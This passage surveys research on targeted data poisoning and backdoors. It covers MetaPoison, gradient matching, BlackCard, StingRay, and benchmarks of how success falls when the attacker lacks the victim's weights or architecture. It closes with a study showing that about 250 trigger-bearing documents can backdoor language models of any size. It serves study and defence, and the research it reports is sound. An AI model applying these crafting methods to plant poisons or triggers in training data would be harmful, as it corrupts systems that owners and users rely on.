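An owner who trains from random weights has no fixed extractor in which to surround anything. *MetaPoison* deals with this by simulating part of the owner's training. Let D be the clean data, P the poisons, L the training loss and θ₀ the weights of a substitute. Let T(θ) be the loss on the target if its label were the one the attacker wants. The attacker computes two ordinary training steps on the poisoned data,

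θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(D ∪ P, θ₀),
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(D ∪ P, θ₁),

and works out how changing each pixel of the poisons would change T(θ₂). He then moves the pixels in the direction that reduces it. The constant α is the size of a training step. A low T(θ₂) means that two steps of training on the poisons bring the network closer to the mistake he wants.

Two training steps are a tiny part of a real run, and poisons made on one network worked only for that network at that point in its training. The attack therefore uses 24 substitute models at different stages, from nearly untrained to well trained. Each trains a little further between updates of the poisons, and restarts from new random weights when its training ends. The poisons then have to push a model toward the attacker's goal whatever its starting weights and however far it has trained.

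With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 1 per cent, the attack succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The researchers tested ten targets for each pair and trained six victim models for each target. The success rate fell sharply as the share of poisons dropped from 1 to 0.1 per cent, though a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. Poisons made by feature collision never worked, however many were used.

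The attack also transferred between architectures, but unevenly. Poisons made on a ResNet20 worked more than 70 per cent of the time on two quite different networks. Poisons made on a VGG13, one of those two networks, did much worse on the ResNet20. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can still choose the substitute, and some substitutes are evidently better than others. Changes to the victim's learning rate, batch size and other settings reduced success only moderately.

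The same method is more efficient than feature collision when the owner fine-tunes a known network. Under conditions close to those in which Shafahi and colleagues tested 50 overlaid poisons, it succeeded every time with about 25 poisons and no overlay. The poisons' features did not collide with the target's, so a defence that looks for collisions might miss them.

### Matching the target's gradient

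Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with this simulation would take more than 500 days on one of their graphics processors. Their own attack took less than four hours. The attacker's task would be easy if he could put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, because training would then change the weights to fit that label. A labeller would notice this, so in their attack he instead tries to make the poisons change the weights in the same direction.

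Let a be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, which has one entry for each weight in the network, and let q be the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels. The attacker alters the poisons' pixels to minimise

1 − (a · q) / (‖a‖ ‖q‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their sizes. Suppose that, in a network with two weights, a = (3, 4) and two poisons have gradients (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Neither gradient points the same way as a, but their sum, (0.6, 0.8), does, and is a fifth of the size. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradients change greatly in size during training.

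They prove that if the angle stays favourable throughout training and the owner's steps are small enough, each step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The attacker can't ensure that the angle stays favourable, because he computes the match only at the weights of one trained substitute. However, the average angle did stay favourable throughout in a ResNet-18 trained on the poisons, while it became unfavourable in one trained on clean data.

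The attacker needs to anticipate how the owner prepares the images. Most owners randomly shift, crop and mirror their training pictures, which is called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time when the owner didn't do this. When the owner did and the attacker hadn't planned for it, the success rate was only 32.5 per cent. It rose to 91 per cent when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons. The attacker needed to know what kind of changes to expect, but not which ones the owner's program would make to each picture.

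Geiping and colleagues then made poisons on a ResNet-18 and tried them on other architectures, with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a tighter limit on the pixels:

| Substitutes | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Extra copies of ResNet-18 helped against a ResNet-18 victim but not against VGG11. Adding VGG11 networks to the substitutes raised success against VGG11 from 7 to 35 per cent. An attacker who can't find out the victim's architecture can therefore use several likely ones as substitutes, but the last row covers only a case where one of them matched the victim's.

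On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, an attack that altered 0.05 per cent of them succeeded 80 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The attacker doesn't have to train a substitute for ImageNet, because trained networks can be downloaded.

### Tests on a commercial service

Both research groups also tried their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier on a dataset the customer uploads. The customer doesn't know the architecture or the training settings, so these tests are closer to an attack on a real unknown victim than tests on networks the researchers trained themselves.

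*MetaPoison* reports training 20 models on Google Cloud AutoML, two for each of ten target birds, using CIFAR-10 with poisons made on a ResNet20. With 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned, more than 15 per cent of the models classified the target as a dog. Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet to the same service with 0.1 per cent of the images poisoned, for a single target. In five runs, the model ranked the label they wanted first once and in its top five every time.

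These results show that poisons can work on a commercial system whose design is hidden, but that they work less often there. Five runs with one target are too few to estimate a success rate. In both tests the researchers supplied the entire training set, so the architecture and settings were the only things they didn't know.

### Why some substitutes work better than others

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a theory of transferability for both evasion and poisoning. Suppose the attacker can change an input by a total distance of at most ε. For small changes, the damage to the victim is roughly the change multiplied by the victim's gradient, which gives the rate at which the attacker's goal improves as each entry of the input changes. An attacker who knows the victim moves straight along this gradient, v. One who has only a substitute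 moves along the substitute's gradient, s, and achieves

ε (s · v) / ‖s‖, which is at most ε‖v‖.

The ratio of the two is again the cosine of an angle, this time between s and v. If s = (1, 0), v = (3, 4) and ε = 1, an attacker who knew the victim's model would do 5 units of damage, and one who used the substitute would do 3. The cosine is 0.6, so the attacker loses 40 per cent of the effect by not knowing the model. These gradients are taken with respect to the entries of an input, whereas Geiping and colleagues match gradients taken with respect to the weights of a network.

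The theory implies that success depends on three things. The first is the size of the victim's gradient, which tends to be larger in complex models that fit their data closely, so these models are easier to attack whatever the substitute. The second is the angle between the victim's gradient and the substitute's. The third is how much the substitute's loss would change if the attacker had trained it on a different sample of the same data, since an attack that relies on peculiarities of one sample is unlikely to transfer.

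Demontis and colleagues found that the best substitutes for poisoning were generally about as complex as the victim, whereas evasion attacks transferred best from simple substitutes. Owners control complexity partly through regularisation, a training penalty that discourages extreme weights, so the researchers advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the victim regularises. Partial knowledge of the training method therefore measurably helps an attacker, even without any weights. In some tests, poisons made on a substitute did more damage than poisons made on the victim's own type of model, apparently because the optimiser got stuck less easily.

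This theory fits the tests on deep networks, where poisons transferred worst to the networks least like the substitutes, such as GoogLeNet and VGG11. But the evidence for it comes from a different kind of attack, meant to lower overall accuracy. Demontis and colleagues' poisons made up as much as 20 per cent of small training sets of handwritten digits or faces, and were built on simple classifiers such as logistic regression. Neural networks largely resisted those built on simple linear substitutes. The theory is also less useful for predicting failures than for explaining them, because an attacker can't measure the angle without access to the victim's gradient.

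### A claim to need almost no knowledge

Guo and Liu (2020), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, make a stronger claim for an attack they name BlackCard. They call it "knowledge-oblivious" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker still needs to know the task, such as recognising traffic signs, and the labels the victim uses.

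The attacker downloads a model that someone has already trained for a similar task, with extractor f. He trains a copy of it to give the target t the label of the base example b. Let A(x) be this copy's confidence that an image x belongs to the base class, from 0 to 1. The poison is the x that minimises

‖x − b‖² + α( |A(x) − 1| − ‖f(x) − f(b)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² ).

The first and last terms are those of an ordinary feature collision. The other two require the altered copy to put the poison in the base class with near certainty, and the poison's features to be far from the base example's. Guo and Liu reason that the copy must then be classifying the poison by the features it shares with the target. If the victim learns to classify the poison the same way, it should put the target in the base class too. They report success rates close to 100 per cent, even when they deliberately chose a weaker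 model to download.

Their reasoning doesn't guarantee this. The victim may learn the poison's label for a different reason than the copy does. The poison still looks like the base example to a person, and the victim's extractor may still give the two similar features even though f no longer does. Guo and Liu answer that the early layers of well-trained networks extract similar features, and that the owner's model is probably at least as good as the attacker's. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, collisions across 18 substitutes at once never worked more than half the time, which suggests that the features often aren't similar enough. Guo and Liu also pair the models they list for their experiments with standard public datasets such as CIFAR-10. If the victims learned from the same datasets, the attacker benefited from shared data without having to know it.

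### What these attackers still know

None of these attackers has the victim's weights, but all of them have an image of the target, or at least several views of the object. All of them know the task and the classes, since they have to choose base examples that the owner will label correctly. They also have data like the victim's, or a network that has learned from such data:

| Attack | Networks the attacker used | Data the attacker used |
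|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope and Bullseye Polytope | 12 or 18 trained substitutes | the extractor's training set, part of it, or other images from the same collection |
| *MetaPoison* | 24 substitutes at different stages of training | the victim's full training set |
| Gradient matching | usually one trained network | the images to be poisoned, and a network that had learned from the same dataset |
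| BlackCard | one downloaded model | the target, a base example and the list of labels |

The attacker also has to guess how the owner will train. Poisons that surround the target only in the final features can work if the owner freezes the feature extractor, but almost never work if the owner retrains every layer.

Public datasets and models meet most of these needs for an attacker whose target classifies photographs of animals. The maker of a luggage scanner is harder to attack this way, because an outsider would first have to collect thousands of similar scans or find a model trained on some.

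## How much success is lost when knowledge is missing

Poisons made on substitute models sometimes work on a network the attacker has never seen, but less often than poisons made on the victim's own extractor. Suciu and colleagues measured the difference by removing one kind of knowledge at a time from a single attack, and Schwarzschild and colleagues by running six attacks under the same conditions. Their results are strong evidence that an owner is safer when outsiders know little about the system, although part of the drop in success they found has other causes.

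### What the attacker expects and what happens

Suciu and colleagues designed an attack called StingRay, which works on neural networks and on simpler classifiers. The attacker trains a substitute model and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base example that is already close to the target in feature space.
2. Copy some of the target's features into it to make a poison.
3. Retrain the substitute with all the poisons made so far.
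4. Stop if the substitute gives the target the wanted label, or if the budget has run out.

The attacker releases a set of poisons only if it has worked on the substitute, so each experiment has three success rates, measured as shares of all attempts. The perceived rate is the share that worked on the substitute. The actual rate is the share that the attacker released and that worked on the victim. The potential rate is the share that would have worked on the victim if the attacker had released every set.

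One target was a detector of malicious Android apps. It is a linear classifier with 545,333 possible features, such as the permissions an app requests. It adds up the weights of the features an app has and flags the app if the total is high enough. The attacker tries to get a particular malicious app past the detector by adding some of that app's features to harmless apps. The researchers made 1,717 attempts, each with at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5 per cent of the training set.

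| What the attacker lacked | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |
| The exact training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| The strength of regularisation | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| 90% of the training data | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| All the training data (had 43,865 similar apps) | 36% | 29% | 39% |
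| All the training data (had 8,514 similar apps) | 53% | 21% | 24% |

Hiding features from the attacker protected the detector best. It also misled the attacker, who expected more than three quarters of the attempts to work when at most 12 per cent did. For example, suppose a malicious app has five suspicious features, each with a weight of 2, and the detector flags any app whose total is above 0. The attacker knows only one of the five features and adds enough poisoned samples containing it to lower its weight from 2 to −1. On the attacker's substitute detector, the app's total falls from 2 to −1, so the app passes. On the real detector, the total falls from 10 to 7, so the app is still flagged.

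Too little training data has a similar effect. The attacker with 8,514 similar apps expected more success than the one with 43,865 but achieved less. A model trained on few examples is presumably easier to manipulate, so testing poisons on it is a poor way to tell whether they are strong enough.

An attacker who knows this can release every attack, whatever its result on the substitute. That would have raised success from 35 to 48 per cent when only the regularisation was unknown, almost the rate with full knowledge. With hidden features it would have added only a percentage point or two. The attacker could also keep adding poisons after an attack succeeds on the substitute. The typical successful attack with hidden features used about 50 of a possible 425 poisons, so there was room for many more. But these would still contain only the features the attacker knew about, and in the invented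 example they would have to push one weight down to −8 to cancel the other four.

### Why the image results look so different

Suciu and colleagues also ran StingRay on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with 100 targets and up to 64 poisons for each. It succeeded 70 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, although the attacker expected 78 per cent. The researchers attributed the difference to the training software, which processed the examples in an unpredictable order, so even a fully informed attacker could not reproduce the victim's weights exactly.

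Limiting the attacker's knowledge made little further difference. Success was 65 per cent when the substitute had one layer fewer than the victim, and 67 per cent when one of its layers had half as many units. When the attacker could see only the middle of each picture, success was 63 or 71 per cent, depending on the size of the crop. An attacker who didn't have all the victim's training images succeeded 62 to 69 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that keeping the architecture secret does little to protect an image classifier.

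The test doesn't support such a general conclusion. A network with one layer missing still closely resembles the victim, much more than GoogLeNet resembled the substitutes in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The attacker with an "unknown" training set apparently still had 80 per cent of the victim's images.

The attacker also had unusual control over when the poisons entered training. Training software feeds images to a network in small batches, here of 32, and changes the weights after each one. The researchers started from a trained network and updated it with batches in which 4, 16 or all 32 images were poisons, choosing whichever number worked best. Poisons therefore made up at least 12.5 per cent of each batch. Successful attacks used about 16 poisons on average. If an outsider had added 16 poisons to a training set of 50,000 images and the owner had shuffled it, only about one batch in a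 hundred would have contained any.

An evasion attack on images in the same paper lost far more success when knowledge was missing. It fooled a classifier of handwritten digits 80 per cent of the time with full knowledge, but at most 7 per cent of the time when the attacker had worked from cropped pictures. Attacks on images or neural networks therefore don't always lose as little success as the poisoning test did.

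Some attackers who know everything still fail because they can't change the features that matter. Suciu and colleagues' fully informed malware writer succeeded only 32 per cent of the time when restricted to the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Another model they attacked predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, partly from what people wrote on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but couldn't alter the official databases that the model also used, and succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts. For a third model, which predicted data breaches, the success rate was 63 per cent for an attacker with wide control over the features and 5 per cent for one with little. In these cases, using sources that outsiders can't write to helps protect the model, even if its whole design is public.

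### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack under conditions close to those of its original paper, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each test, with randomly chosen targets and classes. The table gives their results for feature collision and the convex polytope attack.

| Change from the original conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | What the attacker no longer knew |
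|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | nothing |
| Data augmentation and a more usual training method | 51% | 12% | nothing |
| A ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used one) | nothing |
| No pixel may change by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | nothing |
| Extractor trained on a different image collection | 16% | 100% | nothing |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | the exact target |
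| Victim with a different architecture | 4% | 16% | the architecture and weights |

The owner in the second row rescales the pixel values, uses data augmentation and trains with stochastic gradient descent, the most common method for image networks. The attacker still has the resulting network, so no knowledge is missing. The network is simply harder to poison. (For the convex polytope attack the paper gives 12 per cent in its detailed results and 19 in its main text.)

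In the last row, feature collision's success rate fell from 92 to 4 per cent against an unknown ResNet-18. The change of victim model explains this fall without secrecy. The original attack used a variant of AlexNet, and feature collision also scored 4 per cent against a ResNet-18 when the attacker, as far as the description shows, had the same model.

The results for the hidden-trigger attack, one of the two backdoor attacks in the study, separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of changing the victim. The attack's poisons collide with pictures that carry the trigger. It succeeded 69 per cent of the time under its original conditions, 18 per cent against a ResNet-18, and 2 per cent against a ResNet-18 when the attacker had made the poisons on a different architecture. Of the 67 points lost, about 51 therefore came from the change of victim and 16 from the missing knowledge.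 The convex polytope results don't allow this separation, because the unknown victim was a MobileNetV2 and there is no result for a MobileNetV2 that the attacker knew about.

A larger dataset can also lower the success rate of an attacker who knows the extractor, even when the share of poisons stays at 1 per cent. In the researchers' later benchmark, the convex polytope attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, and 2 per cent of the time with 250 among 25,000.

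The loss from an inexact target is easier to interpret, since mirroring the picture changed nothing else. Mirroring reduced the success of the convex polytope attack less than that of feature collision. An owner who can't hide the model may still benefit if the attacker can't predict exactly what the camera will record. But Aghakhani and colleagues showed, using photographs of cars, that an attacker with several views of an object can recover part of the lost success.

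### The benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark tested every attack under the same conditions. Each pixel of a poisoned image could differ from the original by at most 8 out of 255. In the transfer-learning tests, the victim froze a feature extractor and trained a new last layer. The attacker always had one extractor, which the victim also used in the white-box tests. In the black-box tests, the victim used one of two others with different architectures.

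For the CIFAR-10 tests, all the extractors were trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The attacker had a ResNet-18 and placed 25 poisons among 2,500 training images. In the tests on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, the attacker had a VGG16 and placed 250 poisons. The "from scratch" columns are for victims that trained every layer from random weights, with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet.

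| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
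| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

An appendix gives slightly different transfer-learning figures for CIFAR-10, such as 16 and 3.5 per cent for feature collision, but the pattern is the same. No attack succeeded more than 10.5 per cent of the time against an unknown extractor. Bullseye Polytope lost about nine tenths of its success on both datasets. This loss is the study's best evidence that secrecy helps, because the attack clearly works under these conditions when the attacker has the extractor.

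The real effect of a black-box attack may be even smaller than the success rates in the table. The unpoisoned classifiers, trained on so few images, got 20 to 25 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen target would end up in the attacker's class 2 or 3 per cent of the time without any attack. Compared with that, a success rate of 7 or 8.5 per cent is a modest effect, and some of the lowest rates in the table may reflect no effect.

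Gradient matching's 26 per cent from-scratch success rate on CIFAR-10 is an average of 45 per cent on a ResNet-18, 25 on a MobileNetV2 and 8 on a VGG11. The attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18, so the 45 per cent is a grey-box result, for an attacker who knew the architecture but not the weights. The from-scratch results on TinyImageNet are all grey-box, because the victim was always a VGG16, like the attacker's own model. They also rest on only 25 trials per attack, so Bullseye Polytope's 44 per cent could easily be 10 points too high or too low.

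### Missing weights or missing architecture

The benchmark's black-box victims differed from the attacker's model in both architecture and weights. Aghakhani and colleagues separated the two effects by testing the benchmark's own poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85 to 10 per cent. On four other architectures it was barely lower, at 6 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the loss therefore came from not having the weights, and without them, knowing the architecture made almost no difference.

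With gradient matching, by contrast, success depended heavily on whether the attacker had the right architecture. This is probably because the two attacks rely on different information. Bullseye Polytope, used with a single model, fits the poisons to the features that one set of weights produces. Gradient matching is meant for victims who start from random weights, so the attacker already works without knowing the weights, and the architecture is one of the main things left to know.

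StingRay lost only 5 points on images when its substitute was missing a layer, even though such a substitute can't have the victim's weights. Bullseye Polytope lost 75 points from a change of weights alone. A likely reason for StingRay's smaller loss is that its poisons were concentrated in batches. An owner who shuffles a large training set should expect a drop in attack success closer to the benchmark's.

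### More substitutes and more poisons

The benchmark limits the attacker to a single substitute model, although attackers who don't know the victim model usually use many. In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks that used several architectures and more poisons. The table gives success rates against unknown extractors on CIFAR-10.

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision, one substitute | Feature collision, several | Convex polytope, one substitute | Convex polytope, several |
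|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

With several substitute models, the attack worked almost as well against unknown victims as against known ones. At 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 79 per cent of the time in the white-box test and 69 per cent in the black-box test. At 50 poisons, it did about equally badly in both. Using several substitutes lowers the attack's success against any one of them but raises it much more against other models. With a single substitute, the same attack reached 93 per cent against a known extractor.

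This is the best answer to the benchmark's low black-box figures, but it requires many poisons. The dataset had only 250 images per class, so 250 poisons are as many as the whole base class. Even 50 are a fifth of it, and the same researchers found that the largest source of pictures in an image search supplied about 8 per cent of a class on average. With the number of poisons an outsider might manage to place, the attack on an unknown victim still fails about four times in five. The gain also depends on at least one substitute resembling the victim. Geiping and colleagues' poisons worked on a VGG11 only after they had added VGG11 networks to the set of substitutes.

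Aghakhani and colleagues did better with far fewer poisons, succeeding 42.5 per cent of the time with five among 500 images. They allowed larger pixel changes than the benchmark does, but that explains only part of the difference. When they reduced the limit to 3 per cent of the pixel range, about the same as the benchmark's, they still succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

As in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the victims were also easier to attack, because the last layer overfitted and the substitute models were trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues reached a success rate of 20 to 25 per cent without shared images. That is perhaps the fairest estimate for a well-prepared attacker who has neither the weights nor the victim's data, and it is still two or three times the benchmark's rate.

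In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues addressed Schwarzschild and colleagues' objection to reusing the pre-training images. They fine-tuned networks trained on CIFAR-10, with every layer free to change, on photographs of cars from a separate collection. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the convex polytope attack 34 per cent. Changing the image collection therefore doesn't protect an owner by itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the convex polytope attack's success rate rose from 88 to 100 per cent after such a change.

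### One success among many victims

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls. If an attack works on each victim with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success among n victims is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding against each victim, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding against at least one of 20 victims is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An attacker who poisons a public dataset could easily reach 20 victims. Carlini and colleagues logged more than 800 downloads of web-scale datasets in six months.

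The calculation fails if the victims all receive the same poisons. Suppose one set of poisons in ten works on every victim and the other nine work on none. The attack then works 10 per cent of the time on average, but 20 victims give the attacker the same 10 per cent chance of success as one. In a milder case, half the sets never work and the other half work on each victim with probability 0.2. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one success among 20 victims is about 49 per cent.

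Results are likely to cluster like this for three reasons. Every victim is tested on the same target, and some targets are hard to make any network misclassify. The attacker crafts all the poisons on one set of substitutes, so they tend to work on victims that resemble those substitutes and fail on the rest. If many victims use the same frozen public extractor, they differ only in their last layers and all compute the same features for the target and for each poison.

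*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong the clustering can be. The researchers took 100 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to try to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They tried each of these 900 attacks on eight victim models that started from different random weights. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training method.

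The average success rate was 78.94 per cent. Of the attacks, 58.67 per cent worked on all eight models, and 17.44 per cent worked on fewer than 40 per cent of the models. If the eight results for each attack had been independent, with the same 78.94 per cent chance of success every time, those figures would have been about 15 per cent and 1 per cent. Most of the variation was therefore between attacks rather than between models, so an attacker who failed on one of these models would have had a worse than average chance on the next.

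These victims all had the architecture the attacker expected, so the clustering could be weaker or stronger in a black-box attack. But the figures rule out 88 per cent as a general estimate. That estimate would be more accurate for an attacker who made separate poisons for each victim and aimed at a different target each time, which takes more work and more write access.

Choosing the target can help more than adding victims. Xu and colleagues trained a clean network many times and scored each picture by how often the network classified it correctly across all runs and passes through the data. The average attack success rate was 93.83 per cent for pictures with low scores and fell as low as 47.28 per cent in some classes for pictures with high scores. Computing the score requires no access to a poisoned model, so an attacker with similar data could presumably estimate it on substitute networks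 and pick a target that clean networks have trouble classifying.

An attacker with one fixed victim and one fixed target has neither advantage. If a smuggler has a 10 per cent chance of getting a particular suitcase past a particular scanner, that chance is no better because the same poisons might work at 19 other airports. The smuggler could try again when the owner next retrains the scanner, but if the first attempt failed because the suitcase was a hard target, the second would probably fail for the same reason.

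### Tests on newer models

The networks in the benchmark date from the 2010s. Many current image systems use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Transformers might share more or fewer features with one another than the older networks do, so the gap between white-box and black-box success could be different for them.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), which studies a way of cleaning images before training on them, repeats part of the benchmark. At the setting that left the classifier most accurate, feature collision succeeded 13 per cent of the time in the white-box test and 7 per cent in the black-box test. The two backdoor attacks succeeded between 2 and 7.5 per cent of the time. These results fit the original ones, but the victim models were again a ResNet18, a VGG16 and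 a MobileNetV2.

*Wicked Oddities* (2024) provides some evidence that knowledge carries over from older networks to transformers. It studies backdoor attackers who can alter only a few training images and must choose which ones. Using a downloaded ResNet50 to choose 500 images, instead of choosing at random, raised the success rate of one backdoor on a vision transformer from 11 to 47 per cent. The benefit was uneven. On a second transformer, trained to recognise traffic signs, the same backdoor's success rate went from 6.7 to 7.5 per cent, while that of another kind rose from 27 to 55. The attacker in these tests uses the substitute model only to select images, which is less demanding than computing a collision, where the poison has to match the features of one extractor closely.

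Other recent work addresses different questions. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) includes vision transformers among its victims, but its attacker aims to lower overall accuracy and uses at least 1,500 poisons. In an October 2026 paper on cleaning poisoned data, Han and colleagues ran feature collision and Bullseye Polytope with an attacker who has the victim's extractor. Xu and colleagues also chose a well-informed attacker, arguing that performance drops severely when attacks are made through substitutes. The September 2026 version of their paper still cites Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark as its evidence for that drop.

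None of these studies tests a targeted attack on a vision transformer both with and without access to its weights, so the gap in success for transformers remains unknown. For the older networks, the studies provide no evidence that the gap has narrowed.

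## Poisoning that needs no knowledge of the model

The attacks that lost most of their success against an unknown feature extractor had fitted each poison to a network's features. Other attackers add examples in which a particular pattern always appears with a particular label, and rely on the model to learn the connection when its owner trains it. They can do this without computing any features.

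### Why the attacker can ignore the model

Suppose an attacker can add scans to the luggage company's training set and also choose their labels. They take scans of bags with knives inside, put a sticker on each bag and label them all "safe". In an invented scanner simple enough to write down, each bag gets the score

s = a·knife + b·sticker + c,

where "knife" and "sticker" are 1 if the bag has one and 0 if it doesn't. The scanner passes the bag if s is above 0. The company's own scans of knives without stickers carry the label "unsafe", so training has to make a + c negative. The poisons carry the label "safe", so training also has to make a + b + c positive. With a = −5 and c = 2, both conditions hold only if b is greater than 3. Every scanner of this kind that fits the data will therefore pass a knife with a sticker. Bags without a sticker are unaffected by b, so the owner's tests look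 normal.

The attacker didn't choose these weights and doesn't need to know them. A neural network has far more weights, but the same conditions apply. It could also fit the poisoned scans by memorising each one, though this is less likely when many different bags carry the same sticker.

Mislabelled examples can also work without a trigger if the attacker knows the target. Carlini and colleagues often succeeded this way with miscaptioned copies of ordinary pictures, which can be made without knowing the model's weights.

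Using a model gives an attacker two advantages. A labeller would correct a knife marked "safe", but would accept the labels on Shafahi and colleagues' poisons. Those poisons also work without any change to the target, whereas the backdoor attacker has to get a sticker onto the bag.

Knowing a model can also reduce the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs, though not reliably. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest share of poisoned data with which various backdoors succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. BadNets, which stamps a small patch on images and changes their labels, uses no model and needed 7 per cent. Narcissus, which depends on a model, needed 0.05 per cent and kept the labels correct. But WaNet also depends on a model and needed 10 per cent, while AdaptivePatch uses no model and needed 0.3 per cent.

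### What black-box image backdoors still assume

These minimum shares also depend on which images the attacker alters. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used far fewer poisoned images to carry out BadNets and Blended, an attack that lays a faint pattern over the whole picture. They altered 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and between 23 and 150 images in two other collections. The success rate averaged 96.30 per cent across the six combinations of attack and collection.

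Their method avoids choosing near-duplicates when the attacker can poison only a few images. It runs a public, pretrained network over all the images outside the attacker's target class and groups them by their features, with one group per poison. It then picks the image nearest the centre of each group. This raised the attack's success rate by an average of 4.60 percentage points over the best of six other selection methods. The public network doesn't have to resemble the victim's, because the attacker uses it only to choose varied images.

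Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure. But the attacker has the whole released training set, and can replace images in it and change their labels. A dishonest publisher of a dataset or an intruder on the site that hosts it could do this, but someone who can only send in pictures for the owner to label could not.

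In the Eminence attack, described in *The Eminence in Shadow*, the attacker uses a substitute network to train a faint trigger pattern that moves any image carrying it towards the centre of the target class in feature space. The attacker then poisons images from the sparsely populated region between classes, where a few labels can move the boundary a long way. Feng, Pu and colleagues report at least 90 per cent success with no more than 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned, which would be five images in CIFAR-10.

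Their black-box attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its data, but has a pretrained substitute and a small dataset of public or synthetic images. Part of the attack's success may come from the trigger rather than the poisons, since a pattern that pushes features towards a class can fool some unpoisoned networks. That part would depend on transfer between models, as evasion does.

### A near-constant number of documents

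Large training sets seem to protect language models against attackers who know nothing about the models, because any outsider's contribution is a tiny share of the data. In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They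 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

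With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the largest model's training tokens, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data dilutes the poisoned documents, but that larger models learn from fewer examples. If the two effects roughly cancel, an owner gains little protection by training a larger model on more data. The attacker's task may even get easier, because a larger crawl includes more sites where someone could place the same 250 documents.

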